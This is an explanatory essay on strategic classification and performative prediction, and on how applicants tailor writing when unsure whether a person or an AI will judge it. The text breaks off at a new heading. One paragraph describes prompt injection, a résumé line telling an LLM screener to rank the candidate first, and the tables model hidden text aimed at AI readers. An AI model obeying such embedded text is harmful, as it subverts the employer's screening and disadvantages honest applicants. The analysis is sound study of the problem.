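# How people change their writing when an AI might be the one reading it

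## How gaming is modelled when the rule is known

A job applicant writing a cover letter usually cannot tell who or what will judge it. A recruiter may read the whole letter, software may score and reject it before a recruiter sees it, or a recruiter may read only a two-line summary written by a language model. The best draft depends on the reader, because repeating phrases from the job advertisement can help with a program that counts matching words but can bore a person. Companies that publish annual reports and researchers who submit papers also have to choose which reader to write for.

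*Tailoring* means changing a text to suit the reader one expects, honestly or not. An *AI reader* is any automated system that scores, ranks or summarises a text to inform a decision, from a word counter to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Most of the theory about how people respond to automated judgement is older than chatbots and comes from two connected fields. *Strategic classification* studies decision rules whose subjects spend effort or money changing their inputs to get a better result. *Performative prediction* studies models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. Both fields start with the case in which everyone knows the rule, which is easier than the applicant's.

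### A published rule and the best response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) described the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. Jury is the decision-maker, such as an employer. It knows the cost to people of changing their features, which are the attributes the rule uses, and it publishes a rule f that accepts some features and rejects others. Contestant represents everyone who faces the rule. Contestant reads f and may change the original features x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′). Jury earns credit for each decision on x′ that matches the right decision about x. Because Jury commits first, it has to allow for Contestant's response to the rule. Economists call this order of play a Stackelberg game.

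A person's *best response* is the change with the greatest benefit minus cost, given what they believe about the rule, or the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′). Someone who already passes changes nothing, while someone who fails finds the lowest-cost x′ that passes and adopts it only if acceptance is worth that cost.

The standard example of gaming involves the number of books in a home, which correlates with a child's success at school. A school could use that number to pick students, and parents who hear of this can buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues reserve the word "gaming" for moves of this kind, which break no rule but bring an unintended advantage. A later paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), instead defines gaming by its effect. It counts an action as gaming if it enhances only the observable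 features, and as improvement if it enhances the true attributes too. This wider definition suits written applications, where lies and harmless polish can affect the same score. Here, *gaming* means tailoring that raises the score without raising the quality the score stands for, and *improvement* means responding to a rule in a way that does raise that quality.

An evaluator who sees only the features often cannot tell real effort from gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) uses the example of a class with a test and graded homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of either shortcut adds 3 points to one of them. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating.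 If each mark counts for half, an hour of study is worth 2 points and an hour of either shortcut 1.5, so the student studies. But if the shortcuts add 5 points an hour, half an hour on each adds 2.5 points to both marks, and no grading scheme in which higher marks help can make study the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can induce the effort the evaluator wants exactly when people cannot do better on the features by putting the same effort into some other mix of activities. If any reasonable rule can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the features can too.

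The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) explains the distinction in causal terms. Some features cause the outcome, so changing them changes the person's real qualification. Others are proxies. An extra credit card, for example, may raise a credit score without changing creditworthiness. Correlations in past data do not show which features are causes and which are proxies. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that any procedure for designing rules that reward improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

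### What a higher bar costs the qualified

Take an employer who scores forty applicants, one at each whole number from 50 to 89. Those at 70 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, each added point costs 0.1, and bought points add nothing to ability. With the bar at 70, anyone within 10 points of it can afford the difference, so the ten applicants from 60 to 69 all turn up at 70 and get in. (The one at 60 spends exactly 1 and only breaks even; the example lets such people move.)

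The employer can foresee this and set the bar at 80. An applicant at 69 would then have to spend 1.1 to get a job worth 1, so they don't try to raise their score. The rule accepts all twenty qualified applicants and nobody else. But the qualified applicant at 70 must spend 1, the whole value of the job, on points that make no difference to the work. Under the lower bar, they would have spent nothing.

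| Bar | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants rejected | Average cost for a qualified applicant to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 85 | 0 | 5 | 0.6 |

The last column is the *social burden*, the average effort qualified people must spend to be accepted. It counts the effort of reaching the bar even for those who would rather give up, so it is still rising at 85. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) introduced this measure and proved that the trade-off between accuracy and burden holds for a broad class of cost functions, in which looking more qualified always takes more effort. Once people game, any rule that is more accurate than the one that would be best without gaming also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule, which Jury seeks, imposes the highest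 burden of all the rules worth considering. An employer who can accept a few bad hires might reasonably stop at 75.

The burden also falls unevenly. If each point costs one group 0.2 instead of 0.1, a bar of 80 puts a burden of 0.55 on its qualified members, twice the burden on qualified people outside the group, and its members who score between 70 and 74 will not try to reach the bar. Milli and colleagues show that such gaps widen as the bar rises. They also consider groups that start from different places, with an example about writing. Grammatical errors in a job application may point to a careless candidate, but a meticulous non-native speaker also makes them, so qualified non-native speakers begin further from the bar. Milli and colleagues found a similar skew in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white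 borrowers who repaid theirs.

All of this assumes that the extra points don't make an applicant any better at the job. If applicants had gained the points by learning the job, someone who climbed from 60 to 70 would be qualified on arrival, and a bar of 70 would have been right from the start. An employer who mistakes improvement for gaming therefore raises the bar unnecessarily and leaves everyone worse off.

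### Retraining a rule on the behaviour it caused

Few employers work out the best cutoff in advance. More often they fit a rule to past data, then refit it when it becomes less accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of this cycle. The theory includes strategic classification as a special case, but it also covers cases without gaming. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower may default might charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

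Write θ for the parameters of the deployed model, such as the height of a bar or the weights in a formula. D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once θ is in use; in ordinary machine learning there is a single fixed D. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of the model's error on a case z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

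PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* point is a θ with the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* point is a θ with the lowest loss on its own D(θ), so refitting on those data returns the same model.

The forty applicants show how a stable bar can differ from an optimal one. Suppose the employer starts with a bar of 70 and refits. Eleven people score 70, only one of them qualified, so the employer moves the bar to 71. Applicants cluster at the new bar, the next refit moves it to 72, and so on up to 75. At that point, six of the eleven people at the bar are qualified. Rejecting them all would cause more errors than accepting them, so retraining stops. The bar of 75 is stable but not optimal, since a bar of 80 would produce no errors. The employer cannot learn this from the records, which contain nobody with a score between 65 and 74 and nothing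 about how people would act under a different bar. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers for this reason in a later survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023).

A model can also achieve lower error than a stable one by steering people, without describing them any better. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the coin's own tilt and the pull of the forecast are both set to 0.2, the stable model gives heads a 75% chance, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model gives heads an 83% chance, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model's forecast is wrong, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

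Whether retraining settles down at all depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where

- ε, the sensitivity, bounds how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit;
- β, the smoothness, bounds how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit;
- γ, the strong convexity, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and so on how firmly the data pin down the best model.

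If the parameters move by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, and the slope of the loss shifts by at most βεd. With curvature γ, the minimum of the loss then moves by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. At 0.5, the remaining distance at least halves each round. At 1 or above, retraining never converges in some cases, so the threshold cannot be raised. Under a mild further condition on the loss, stable and optimal points also lie near each other, and the gap shrinks in proportion to ε.

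The theorem assumes gradual responses, but under a hard bar applicants either jump to the bar or do nothing. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) found that if even a small random share of people never game, a hard bar has no stable points and retraining oscillates. In the example, an employer with a bar at 75 would notice honest, qualified applicants at 70 to 74 and lower the bar for them. That would draw in gamers from the 60s, and the employer would have to raise the bar again. Real people also respond less precisely than a best-response model predicts. US credit scores from 2003 show no pile-up at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app rewarded people if it classed them as high earners, and participants who saw its formula tended to adjust in the right direction, but by widely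 varying amounts. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose modelling people as responding to a slightly wrong copy of the rule, which restores stable points and leads to less punishing bars.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) drops the earlier requirement that the model's influence be small. It considers outcomes with a part that does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a video whose watch time a platform predicts. Retraining with a large enough penalty on big predictions then converges, however strong the model's influence. If each predicted minute of watching adds three actual minutes, retraining without a penalty diverges, but any penalty weight above 2 makes it converge. The simplest version of the proof assumes that, for given features, the expected outcome is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the prediction. Gamed text may not fit this assumption,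 because once weak applicants learn to use a phrase, the phrase predicts less than it did, and no formula guarantees by how much.

### What changes when the input is prose

In the example, each point cost 0.1, and gaming could raise a score by up to 10 points. If each point cost 0.01, gaming could raise a score by up to 100 points, so every applicant could reach any threshold on the scale and the score would carry no information. LLMs have similarly reduced the effort of writing.

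Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used applications for coding work to measure how LLMs affected Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs. Before LLMs, tailoring a proposal to a job took effort that able workers were more willing to make, so a tailored proposal gave employers useful information about the worker. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After LLMs spread, this advantage fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market, removing the written signal entirely led employers to hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

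In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform's launch of a tool that drafts a tailored cover letter in one click. Only some membership plans included the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers relied more on work histories, which favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the months they observed, so the losses that Galdin and Silbert calculate remain an estimate of where the market could end up.

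Prose can also be changed in far more ways than a list of numbers. Nobody can evaluate every possible rewrite of a 300-word letter and pick the best, and many applicants will ask an LLM what to change. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether such advice resembles the best response in the theory. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked three OpenAI models how each person should divide effort among features such as education or debt. The LLMs were not shown the decision rule, while the theoretical agents responded to an approximation of it. The table gives the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

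| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable proxy for people who follow LLM advice, which seems fair for averages in most settings. An LLM that beats the theory has not found a better response, because the theoretical agents stop when further effort isn't worth the gain, and the LLMs sometimes continue past that point. The LLMs' advice also spread effort more evenly. In hiring, the theoretical agents put nearly all their effort into computer skills, while GPT-5 also recommended education.

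Loans are the exception. The theoretical agents put most of their effort into holding more real-estate loans, which raised the score but had no bearing on repayment. The score rose by 0.095 and real qualification by only 0.001, so almost all of the gain was gaming. The LLMs advised people to cut their debts and earn more, which barely changed the score. They were probably drawing on general knowledge of what lenders want, which helps little when the rule has an odd quirk. All the inputs were numbers, so the study doesn't show how well LLMs find the quirks of a rule that scores prose.

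With prose it is also harder to say what counts as gaming. Fluent writing is part of a copywriter's job, but for a programmer it is mostly a proxy for other skills, and a single rewrite can make a letter clearer, more flattering and less true. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) offers a model that allows for such mixed effects. A text has many attributes that affect its quality, but the rule penalises only one, such as the frequency of "delve" and other words typical of LLMs. Writers choose how much to use an LLM and how much to reduce the penalised attribute afterwards. Even when that attribute is a real flaw, the penalty can make some texts worse, because their writers use the LLM less and lose the improvements it made elsewhere. Other writers use it more, because they can remove the flaw and keep those improvements. The theorems show that such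 writers can exist, but not how common they are.

When the reader is an LLM, writers can make a further kind of edit that the standard models have no term for. An LLM receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, so words in the document can affect it as instructions do. *Prompt injection* is text placed in a document to steer the language model that processes it, such as a line in a résumé that tells the model to rank the candidate first. Such a line takes seconds to write and adds nothing to the candidate's ability, so it is gaming by any definition. A successful injection changes how the rule operates, while other edits change only the features the rule is applied to. It works only on a machine, and a recruiter who notices the line may well reject the candidate for it.

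## When the writer does not know whether a person or an AI will read

An applicant who is thinking of adding such a line, or only of repeating a few phrases from the job advertisement, has to guess who will read the résumé. The *probability of an AI reader*, p, is the writer's estimate of the chance that an AI and not a person will judge the text. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), workers knew which kind of judge they had, so p was either 1 or 0. For most applicants, p is somewhere in between.

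### Two readers with different tastes

Suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and that tailoring a letter for an AI costs 0.05 in effort. Tailoring raises the chance that an AI accepts the letter from 0.3 to 0.6. It lowers the chance that a person accepts it from 0.4 to 0.3, because people find the repeated phrases tiresome. (These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any study.) The expected gain from tailoring is

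0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.4p − 0.15

which is positive when p is above 0.375. An applicant can therefore have good reason to write for a machine while believing that a person is the more likely reader, because the AI rewards tailoring more than the person punishes it.

Suppose the applicant uses *hidden text*, which software extracts from a document but a person looking at the page does not see. The person's chance of accepting stays at 0.4, and tailoring is worthwhile when p is above 1/6. If people find the hidden text half the time and reject every applicant they catch, their chance of accepting falls to 0.2 and the threshold for p rises to 0.5.

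| Letter | AI accepts | Person accepts | Tailoring pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |
| Visibly tailored | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Hidden text, never found | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| Hidden text, found half the time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Human vigilance has a limited effect here because people can only catch hidden text in the applications they read. Even if they caught every case in those applications, hidden text would still benefit an applicant with p above about 0.64.

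The gain from tailoring also depends on how the employer assigns readers. If the employer picks one reader at random, with p = 0.5, visible tailoring raises the chance of acceptance from 0.35 to 0.45, a gain of 0.10 before the cost of 0.05. If instead an AI screens the letters and a person reads those that pass, both must accept a letter. Assuming the two decide independently, a plain letter succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and a tailored one with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The gain is 0.06, only 0.01 more than the cost. Hidden text that people find half the time gains nothing under this arrangement, because a person reads every letter that the AI passes.

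Part of this difference is because the two-stage process accepts far fewer people. Tailoring helps proportionally more there, raising the chance of acceptance by half, compared with 29% under the random draw. If an employer relaxed both stages to hire as many people as before, tailoring might help applicants more than it did under the random draw. The two stages are also probably less independent than assumed. If the person reads only a summary written by the AI, a line that influences the AI's score may also influence the summary.

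If the employer told each applicant who would read the letter, applicants who expected an AI would tailor and the others would not. When applicants know that half the letters go to an AI, all of them tailor without notice, since 0.5 is above the 0.375 threshold, but only half do with notice. When they know that 30% go to an AI, nobody tailors without notice, but 30% do with it. Keeping the reader secret therefore reduces tailoring only if applicants put the chance of an AI reader below 0.375. In both cases notice leaves the average applicant better off by 0.075, if the readers do not change their standards in response.

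No published model appears to treat the writer as unsure whether the reader is a person or an AI. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), applicants respond to a hiring rule that the employer has committed to, but the AI is a tool the applicants use. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), a recruiter cannot tell whether someone with many papers understands the subject or relied on AI, but the applicant has no similar doubt about the recruiter. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes a real case in which the reader could be either a person or an AI. It cites an estimate that, at most of the conferences and journals examined, 7–15% of reviews show AI use beyond grammar correction, and notes that authors may therefore write with an LLM reviewer in mind. However, it tests whether LLM reviews can be gamed and does not model how an author chooses which reader to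 write for.

The most useful theory concerns people who are unsure of the rule. Applying it here means treating "an AI reads" and "a person reads" as two possible rules. That inference does not appear in the papers, and it works better for some results than for others.

### The price of keeping a rule secret

*Opacity* means hiding the decision rule, or the kind of reader, from the people being judged. People try to work out secret rules, so opacity is not a sure defence against gaming. In Germany, for example, a platform collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring system.

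Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, modelled a firm that chooses a rule f designed to withstand gaming by people who know it, and then keeps f secret. Each applicant sees some earlier cases and their outcomes, forms an estimate f̂ of the rule, and makes the best response to that estimate. The *price of opacity* is the increase in the firm's error rate:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

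The first term in each bracket is the rule in force, and the second is the rule that people respond to.

In the earlier example of forty applicants, a one-point mistake about the bar can matter a great deal. When applicants know the bar is 80, the employer accepts exactly the qualified ones, who start at 70 or more. If the employer hides the bar and everyone believes it is 79, the qualified applicants who start between 70 and 78 raise their scores only to 79, the one already at 79 does nothing, and the employer rejects all ten. The price of opacity is then 10/40, or 0.25. If everyone believes the bar is 81, the damage is smaller. The applicant at 70 gives up, since eleven points would cost 1.1, and ten others raise their scores one point more than they need to.

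Errors multiply this way because people who game a rule change only as much as they think they need to pass. Ghalme and colleagues prove that when secrecy changes someone's outcome, it is always from acceptance to rejection. Some of the people rejected this way are unqualified, so secrecy can lower the firm's error rate. But it must raise the error rate if the people whose outcomes change make up a share of the population more than twice the error rate the firm's rule would have if it were public.

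Ghalme and colleagues also simulated how much keeping the rule secret raised its error rate. With scores drawn from a bell curve, the increase was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few cases. It levelled off at about 30 points as they saw more, even though their estimates of the rule had become very accurate. With 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, the increase was about 9 points for small samples and still about 4 when each applicant had seen 4,096 cases. When samples were small, about half of the creditworthy people who would have got a loan under a known rule were refused under the secret one. One simulated borrower already qualified, but nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan.

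A similar loss could occur when applicants don't know whether a person or an AI will read their letters. An employer that expects applicants to tailor their letters to its AI may set a demanding standard for the AI to apply. A qualified applicant who guesses that a person will read sends an untailored letter and falls short of that standard. Applicants also have a harder time learning from other people's results than in the model, because those who are rejected often don't know who read their letters. If the employer picks the reader at random each time, even an applicant with a complete record of past cases can't be sure who will read the next letter.

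Much of the problem arises because the firm doesn't know how applicants will respond to its secret rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm which does know this can learn a good rule much as it would if the rule were public. By analogy, an employer would need to know what applicants believe about p, and few employers have asked them.

### Telling applicants part of the truth

Firms can also reveal something without revealing everything. In the model of Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, applicants start with a shared set of beliefs about which rule the firm uses. The firm has fixed a rule h and truthfully announces a set of rules that includes h. Applicants discard the rules outside the set, scale up their belief in the remaining ones, and choose the features x′ that maximise

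Pr[h′(x′) = 1] − c(x, x′)

where h′ is a rule drawn from their updated beliefs and c is the cost of the change. This is the published model closest to the two-reader example. With only two possible rules, the first term becomes p times the chance of acceptance by the AI plus 1 − p times the chance of acceptance by the person.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which partial disclosure lets the firm decide every case correctly. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people at 1.9 or above are qualified, the real bar is 2, and raising a score takes effort equal to the increase. If everyone knows the bar, everyone above 1 climbs to 2, and the firm decides only 55% of cases correctly. Suppose instead that people think the bar has a 90% chance of being 1.8 and a 10% chance of being 2, and the firm says only that it is one of the two. Someone at 1.8 already expects to pass with probability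 0.9. Climbing to 2 adds only 0.1 to that probability, which is worth the effort only for people who start at 1.9 or above. So only qualified people reach 2 and pass.

The trick depends on applicants believing that the firm is probably using a bar that it isn't using. Everyone who starts between 0.9 and 1.8, or 45% of all applicants, spends effort to reach 1.8 and gets nothing in return. The results don't include this wasted effort because the firm in the model cares only about accuracy.

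An employer that worries about missing good candidates has a reason to be open about its criteria, while one that worries about bad hires may have a reason to be vague. Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimises wrongful rejections when the bar is on a single scale and set at or above the true cutoff. Saying nothing never leads to more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure does, although partial disclosure sometimes leads to fewer than either.

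These proofs rely on the bars being nested, so that anyone who passes a high bar also passes a lower one. The bars set by an AI and a person with different tastes are not nested, because a tailored letter can do better with one and worse with the other. The theorem therefore does not show that naming the reader would reduce wrongful rejections. In the two-reader example, naming the reader raises the chance of acceptance from 0.45 to 0.5 when half the letters go to each. But it does this for qualified and unqualified applicants alike, and the example does not specify which of them the employer wants.

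The model also requires that all applicants hold the same beliefs and that the firm know what they are. With many possible rules, the calculations can become intractable. This isn't a problem with two possible readers, since the employer can only name the actual reader or leave both possibilities open. The difficulty about beliefs remains, because one applicant may think that a company with thousands of candidates must use software, while another may never have considered it.

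*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models a firm that publishes a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. Applicants plan for the worst case, without assigning probabilities to the rules. For example, a company announces that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, but not both. Candidates who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both. Those who already know both subjects are in a good position, while those who are weak in one may find the preparation too much work. In general, people change their features only if satisfying every rule in the set doesn't take too much effort.

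Such ambiguity can make decisions more accurate. On simulated data, a rule trained without regard to gaming was right 62.9% of the time once people gamed it, compared with 88.4% for one trained to account for gaming. Publishing a set of two rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and a set of three raised it to 99.2%. Each rule draws a straight line between acceptance and rejection, but people have to satisfy all the rules in the set, which lets the firm separate the groups along a bent line. Hiding only the cutoff score doesn't have this effect, because the line stays straight.

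But more ambiguity is not always better. If the rule in use stays the same, adding possibilities can only raise the social burden, because qualified people have more to satisfy. If the firm redesigns its rule as it adds them, the burden can fall, and in one set of simulations it fell at first and then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld also used real employment data from Alabama with simulated gaming. When they trained a rule for full disclosure and added ambiguity afterwards, accuracy soon dropped to 50%, no better than chance on those data. An employer that adds "we may use AI" to an existing process is closer to this case than to one where the firm redesigns its rule.

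In the two-reader example, a plain letter has at least a 0.3 chance of success with either reader. A visibly tailored letter has the same minimum chance, but tailoring lowers the payoff by 0.05, so an applicant who plans for the worst case never sends one, whatever the value of p. Hidden text that nobody finds raises the minimum chance to 0.4, for a payoff of 0.35 after the same reduction, so this applicant always uses it. Uncertainty about the reader may therefore discourage visible tailoring while making it more attractive to hide things from one of the readers.

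Two of Hikri and Rosenfeld's assumptions fit this case badly. The first is that people plan for the worst, which they do when they want a guarantee, but no letter guarantees a job. The second is that the possible rules broadly agree, so that a change made to satisfy one of them also raises the score under the real one. Their training method requires this agreement, which is missing when an AI rewards repeated phrases and a person dislikes them.

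### Drawing the rule, or the reader, by lot

In the Bayesian and ambiguous models, the firm has a definite rule, but applicants do not know which one. A firm can also choose its rule at random and publish the odds. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which this helps. Half of all applicants are qualified and score 2, and the rest are unqualified and score 1. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by raising a score from 1 to 2. If the firm accepts only those who score 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores to 2. No fixed rule is right more than half the time. Suppose the firm instead accepts everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1. Raising a score would then increase an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is only enough to offset the loss,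 so nobody does it. The firm is right 75% of the time, and its only errors are the unqualified applicants it accepts at random.

Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. They prove more generally that, for a single scale and reasonable costs, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to game. It raises the chance of acceptance so gradually along the scale that no step up is worth its cost. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, and is more accurate under certain conditions.

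An employer that draws the reader at random is also using a random rule. In the two-reader example, the employer could remove the incentive for visible tailoring by sending no more than 37.5% of letters to the AI and convincing applicants of this. To remove the incentive for hidden text that nobody finds, the limit would have to be one letter in six. The general theorem doesn't apply directly because it concerns a single scale from less to more qualified, but here too applicants stop tailoring when they expect to lose more from it than they gain.

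Keeping the promise is harder. Braverman and Garg show that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the firm can do even better by breaking its promise. When nobody has gamed the scores, a sharp cutoff sorts applicants better than a lottery. An employer that has persuaded applicants to send plain letters would be similarly tempted to give them all to the AI, which is cheaper. Applicants who suspect this will raise their p and start tailoring again. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require employers to treat identical applicants identically, and that where many institutions choose from the same pool, each gains little from its own restraint.

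Noise in the features can have the same effect without a promise. Suppose the firm in the small example sees a test result instead of the true score, and someone who scores 1 has an even chance of getting a result of 2. The firm accepts everyone with a 2. Buying a guaranteed 2 would again add only 0.5 to an unqualified person's chances, so accuracy is again 75%. The firm cannot take advantage of honest behaviour afterwards because it never sees the true scores. When the writer does not know who will read, the nearest equivalent might be an outside service that assigns letters to readers at random and does not let the employer change the assignment.

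Noise can also make decisions fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two groups with the same qualifications, one of which finds gaming moderately harder than the other. If the firm publishes one precise bar, it sets the bar mainly to suit the larger group, so it judges the smaller group less accurately, whether that group finds gaming harder or easier. With enough noise, gaming is not worthwhile for either group and the difference in accuracy disappears. In some cases overall accuracy rises as well. Choosing the reader at random may still be unfair, because an AI and a person may each have biases, and a random choice would only mix them.

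### When people misjudge the rule

All these models assume that people make the best use of the information they have, even if it is incomplete. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this assumption on 100 people recruited online. Participants advised a family member on how to divide 10 hours between parts of a college application to raise the score an AI system would give it. Some saw only a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. An accurate bar chart showed how much weight each part had. In each part, the first four hours added 5 points each, the next four 2.5 points each, and any further hours 1 point each.

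| Version of the task | Participants | Found the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, people gave too little time to the most important part. On average they fell 2.1 hours short of the best amount with two parts, and 4.1 hours short with four. In the four-part version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. Some people may dislike leaving a part untouched. The participants were imagining someone else's application and had nothing to gain or lose, so real applicants might take more care. But most real applicants, unlike the participants, have not been shown the rule.

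People who misjudge a firm's rule can fall short of the bar, do more than they need to pass it, or decide not to try. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that whether the firm benefits from clumsy gaming depends on who makes the mistakes. If mostly qualified people fall short while unqualified people still get through, the firm would do better with applicants who were skilled at gaming. This can happen even if the firm knows that people misjudge its rule and adjusts the rule in response.

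The same kind of error could affect beliefs about the reader. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe their participants' bias with a standard formula from psychology, which was first devised for probabilities:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Here w(p) is the weight that a person gives to a probability p. A γ of 1 means no distortion, and lower values inflate small probabilities and deflate large ones. Participants who followed this pattern with two unequal parts had a γ of at most 0.64. At that value, someone who knows that an AI reads one letter in ten acts as if the chance were 0.18. In the two-reader example, this is just enough to make undetectable hidden text seem worthwhile when it is not. If people find hidden text half the time, the bias has the opposite effect, and an applicant holds back until p reaches about 0.57 instead of 0.5. The threshold for visible tailoring hardly moves, because the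 formula barely changes probabilities near 0.37. This calculation takes a bias about feature weights and applies it to the chance that an AI is reading, which the study did not examine. *Beyond Rational Illusion*, presented at the same 2026 conference as Hikri and Rosenfeld's paper, also builds psychological biases into strategic classification.

A person can also weigh probabilities perfectly but start from a wrong estimate. An applicant who believes that p is 0.5 will visibly tailor the letter. If an AI actually reads only one letter in five, this applicant loses 0.07 on average, which is more than the loss from effort alone.

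### When some people know more than others

Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, examined how partly disclosing a scoring rule affects two groups, one of which can change its features more easily. The rule gives each feature a weight. People see these weights with random noise added, and the learner controls the amount of noise, σ. At σ = 0, everyone sees the rule exactly. Naive people believe the weights they see, while Bayesian people combine them with their prior beliefs.

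Among naive people, noise changes the gap between the groups' net benefits (the gain in score minus the cost of getting it) but not the average gap between their score gains. Noise leads people to change the wrong features, and the group with lower costs changes them more. As σ grows, this group's advantage in net benefit shrinks to zero and then becomes a growing disadvantage.

In one of Avasarala and colleagues' examples, the formula gives the low-cost group a net benefit of 0.375 under full disclosure and the other group 0.167. At a σ of about 0.67, each group's net benefit is 0.034. Both groups are much worse off than under full disclosure, including the one equality was supposed to help. Choosing a policy only by the gap between the groups would lead to this outcome, which is a good reason to consider each group's net benefit too.

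People who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule trust a noisy signal less, so the gap in scores between the groups stays within bounds. It is often smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure. The results also change if the groups start with different knowledge. For instance, a bank's applicants with formal jobs may know how it treats tax returns and steady salaries, while gig workers may know more about how it treats irregular income. More disclosure is certain to narrow the gap, whatever the weights, only if the group that can adapt more easily already knew everything the other group knew. If the group that can adapt more easily lacked information, disclosure can widen the gap by helping it use its advantage.

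A gap in knowledge about the reader would probably work in a similar way. Suppose one applicant to the employer that sends half of its letters to an AI has a friend at the company who can find out which reader a letter will get. This applicant tailors only for the AI and gets an average net benefit of 0.475, while an outsider who has to guess tailors every time and gets 0.40. Naming the reader publicly would remove that difference, but it would increase the outsider's lead over a third applicant, perhaps someone writing in a second language without any help, from 0.05 to 0.125. For this person the burden of tailoring is 0.35, which is more than tailoring could ever gain, so they always send a plain letter and get 0.35 whether or not the reader is named.

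Telling all writers whether a person or an AI will read their work reduces the advantage of those who could have found out through connections. But it can increase the advantage of those who can more easily tailor their writing to the reader. LLMs are making tailoring easy for most people, so the more important difference between writers is probably whether they know who the reader is.

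## Company reports written for machine readers

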